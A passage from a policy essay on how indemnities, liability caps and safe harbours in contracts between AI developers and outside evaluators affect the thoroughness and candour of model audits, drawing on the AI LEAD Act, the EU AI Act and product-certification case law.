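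Some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop outside auditors of AI systems from gathering data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. It describes the researcher Deborah Raji's proposals to protect auditors and to create a board that would certify them and set standards.

These proposals mostly concern lawsuits over access or honest findings, so a regulator could accept them and still forbid protection for careless work. It could allow a developer to release its evaluator from claims over authorised testing and good-faith warnings, but it would have to write that exception explicitly. A ban that only repeated the SEC staff's phrase "release, indemnify or hold harmless" could void the safe harbours that AI researchers have requested. The California report uses "indemnify" to describe a safe harbour, which is another reason to define the forbidden clauses by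 their effect rather than their name.

European lawsuits over breast implants suggest that even a careful evaluator has reason to fear a negligence claim, which weakens one possible argument for a ban. The French manufacturer PIP had filled its implants with industrial silicone, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP for the EU safety mark. Germany's highest civil court held that TÜV had done its duty and could rely on the manufacturer's documents. French courts found it negligent for the same conduct, according to Langenbucher.

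Applying this to AI is an inference from product safety, but courts may disagree even more about AI because the standards for testing frontier models are less settled. An evaluator might therefore do careful work and still lose, or spend years proving it was careful. Under the safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose, a court or similar body could decide after a dispute arose whether the evaluator had met the conditions, and the evaluator would still have to pay its lawyers in the meantime.

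A regulator could reduce that problem by letting the developer advance the evaluator's legal costs, on condition that the evaluator repays them if it loses the case. This would help a small nonprofit more than the British rule for company auditors, which lets a company reimburse its auditor only after the case. An evaluator that lost might be unable to repay, but the developer would then lose only the legal costs it had advanced.

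### An example of drafting

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, shows how lawmakers might write a ban. It covers contracts between AI developers and deployers, rather than evaluators. Deployers are those who use or operate an AI system for themselves or others. Section 201 would prohibit developers from using these contracts to take away a deployer's rights, rule out a particular court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the system causes. Such a term would be unenforceable, and a developer that included one could be sued.

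In evaluators' contracts too, the clause should be a violation as well as unenforceable. If a ban only made an indemnity unenforceable, the developer could still choose to pay. The evaluator would then depend on the developer's goodwill for money it had no right to collect, which could bias it more than a valid indemnity would. A ban should therefore forbid the payment itself and penalise the company that makes it.

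The word "unreasonably" is harder to copy. The bill does not define it, so although courts could uphold a sensible cap, the parties would not know in advance which caps were sensible. A stated minimum would be easier to insure, but the regulator would have to update it as the cost of AI accidents changed.

The bill also shows why a ban needs precise definitions. An evaluator that runs a model to test it arguably "uses or operates" the model for a commercial purpose, which would make it a deployer. Section 201 does not specify whose liability a contract may not limit, so a court could conceivably use it to void a developer's release of its evaluator. The bill's sponsors probably did not intend this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a rule for contracts with deployers and consumers, and does not mention evaluators.

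The bill's definition of "design" could cause a similar problem because it includes testing and auditing. Anyone who "designs" an AI system for commercial use is a developer, so an injured person might argue that a careless auditor is a developer too. A court would probably reject this argument, since an outside auditor examines a system that somebody else designed. A ban on liability clauses in evaluators' contracts should define evaluators separately and state whose liability it preserves.

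Another part of the bill would be worth copying. A deployer may have to pay for the developer's fault if the developer is insolvent or a court cannot reach it. The deployer can then seek an indemnity from the developer, but not for any share of the harm that the deployer caused. A rule for evaluators could divide losses the same way, so the developer would cover its own fault but not the evaluator's. However, this right to an indemnity would often be worth little, because it arises mainly when the developer cannot pay or is hard to sue.

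The AI LEAD Act had not moved past introduction as of late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Ways around a ban

A developer that could not indemnify its evaluator might ask a parent company, a major investor or a foundation controlled by its founders to do so instead. British law forbids other companies in an audited company's group from indemnifying its auditor, but an investor or foundation may be outside the group.

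A definition of related companies can leave a gap. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a parent company that controls the developer directly. A ban should cover anyone who protects the evaluator at the developer's request or with the developer's money.

A developer could also respond to a ban by raising the evaluator's fee. The ban could still serve its purpose, because an evaluator that keeps the extra money has more to lose. In the model described earlier, an evaluator with $1 million that received another $3 million and kept it in reserve would have $4 million at stake and would test thoroughly. But a very high fee would also make the evaluator dependent on keeping that client.

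Whether a payment works like an indemnity depends more on its timing than its size. If a developer doubled an evaluator's fee for the next year after someone sued the evaluator, the increase would have that effect even if their contract did not mention an indemnity. Regulators could forbid payments that depend on a claim, but informal agreements to make them would be difficult to detect.

Insurance bought by the developer would be the hardest to prohibit. Construction firms already use insurance to avoid bans on indemnities, and in *Abacus* a New York court enforced an insurance clause where a liability cap would probably have failed. Both examples come from other industries, but an AI developer could easily add its evaluator to its own insurance policy.

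A complete ban on developers paying for evaluators' liability insurance would be too strict, because an independent insurer may inspect the evaluator's work and charge more if the testing is poor. A regulator could allow these payments if the evaluator chose the insurer and the developer could not cancel the policy. The evaluator should also have to pay a substantial part of each claim. Insurance from a company that the developer owns should count as an indemnity.

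The EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify some high-risk systems to carry insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this insurance is more likely to cover their liability to the developer than to injured outsiders. A regulator that wants to protect the public should require the policy to cover outsiders' claims.

A regulator could make all these arrangements riskier by requiring the evaluator to certify in its report that nobody had promised it protection that the rules forbid. A false certificate would make the report invalid for any legal purpose. The developer would then risk losing the audit it had paid for, as well as being fined.

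### Three engagements

The table applies the five rules to an unpaid nonprofit that tests a model before release, a paid firm that conducts a legally required audit, and a government institute. The entries are predictions based on the earlier model and on evidence from other fields, since nobody has tried these rules on AI evaluators.

| Rule | Unpaid nonprofit | Paid firm | Government institute |
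|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Little change in testing, but more refusals | Strong reason to be careful, but fewer auditors | Little change in testing, and more risk for taxpayers |
| Minimum-cap rule | The minimum may exceed everything it owns | Best choice, with disclosure | Little change in testing, and more risk for taxpayers |
| Misconduct rule | Best choice, with disclosure of any public report's terms | Too weak, because it permits protection for ordinary carelessness | Useful limit on what developers must cover |
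| Disclosure rule | Useful if it publishes a report | Useful, but insufficient alone | Best choice, with the misconduct rule |
| No rule | A developer could demand an indemnity from it | A developer could reward mild reports with better protection | The public might never learn the terms |

The nonprofit in the first case has $1 million and receives no fee. A ban would not, in the model, make it test more thoroughly, but might discourage it from testing the most dangerous systems. The misconduct rule would let the developer protect it from a ruinous claim over an honest mistake. The rule would also help outsiders who could not otherwise collect from the developer.

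A nonprofit evaluator that takes no money may still want access to the developer's next model, which gives it a reason to write a mild report. An indemnity would weaken its incentive to be candid, because it would have less to lose if the report were too mild. Publishing the indemnity's terms would at least let readers take that into account, though it would add little if the report is only for the developer's engineers.

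In this engagement, the developer should not be allowed to require the unpaid evaluator to indemnify it against outsiders' claims. The nonprofit could not pay a large claim, and the worked example showed that such an indemnity can leave injured people with less. The misconduct rule does not cover indemnities that an evaluator gives a developer, so the regulator would have to prohibit them separately.

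A paid firm doing a compulsory audit can raise its fee to cover the added risk, and the public may rely on its report. The developer also has a reason to prefer an auditor that will approve its work. The misconduct rule is too weak here because it would let the developer indemnify a firm that carelessly tested a model only in English. Disclosure would not stop this either, because the developer needs the audit even if readers dislike the terms.

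The minimum-cap rule would keep the auditor exposed to outsiders' claims and to a substantial claim from the developer. Unlike an indemnity, a cap does not depend on the developer's willingness or ability to pay. The regulator should also allow a release for good-faith warnings, so that the auditor can report a danger without fear of being sued.

The minimum liability cap should be higher for large firms. Suppose outsiders cannot sue, a missed flaw would cost the developer $20 million, and a $50,000 check would cut the chance of missing it by half a percentage point. A firm with a $4 million cap would skip the check, because it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $20,000. If the developer could recover its whole loss, the reduction would be $100,000, and the check would be worth running. A consultancy with billions in assets can bear that risk, so there is a good case for allowing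 it no cap.

If too few auditors are available when compulsory audits begin, regulators could let developers cover outsiders' claims above the minimum. That would be better than abandoning the rule, because auditors would still have to pay the first few million dollars themselves.

The government institute does not earn more by testing carelessly, and a lawsuit will not put it out of business, so forbidding an indemnity would do little to improve its work and might leave taxpayers to pay claims. But a developer that had to cover the institute's gross negligence would have a reason to withhold its riskiest models from voluntary testing. The misconduct rule would remove that reason, and publishing the terms would show whether the institute had accepted unusual protection from a company it was assessing.

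Private contractors working for the institute need different treatment. Langenbucher explains that German technical inspection organisations exercise public authority when they inspect cars, so injured people must claim against the state. The same organisations act as private contractors when they certify products, and people cannot claim against the state for mistakes in that work. A contractor that tests AI models for a government could likewise be unsure whether it shares the government's protection.

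The contract should settle whether the contractor remains liable before testing begins. If it does, it should follow the minimum-cap rule for claims by the institute, because it could increase its profit by doing less work. The government could safely cover outsiders' claims above the minimum, since it has less reason than the company under test to want a favourable result.
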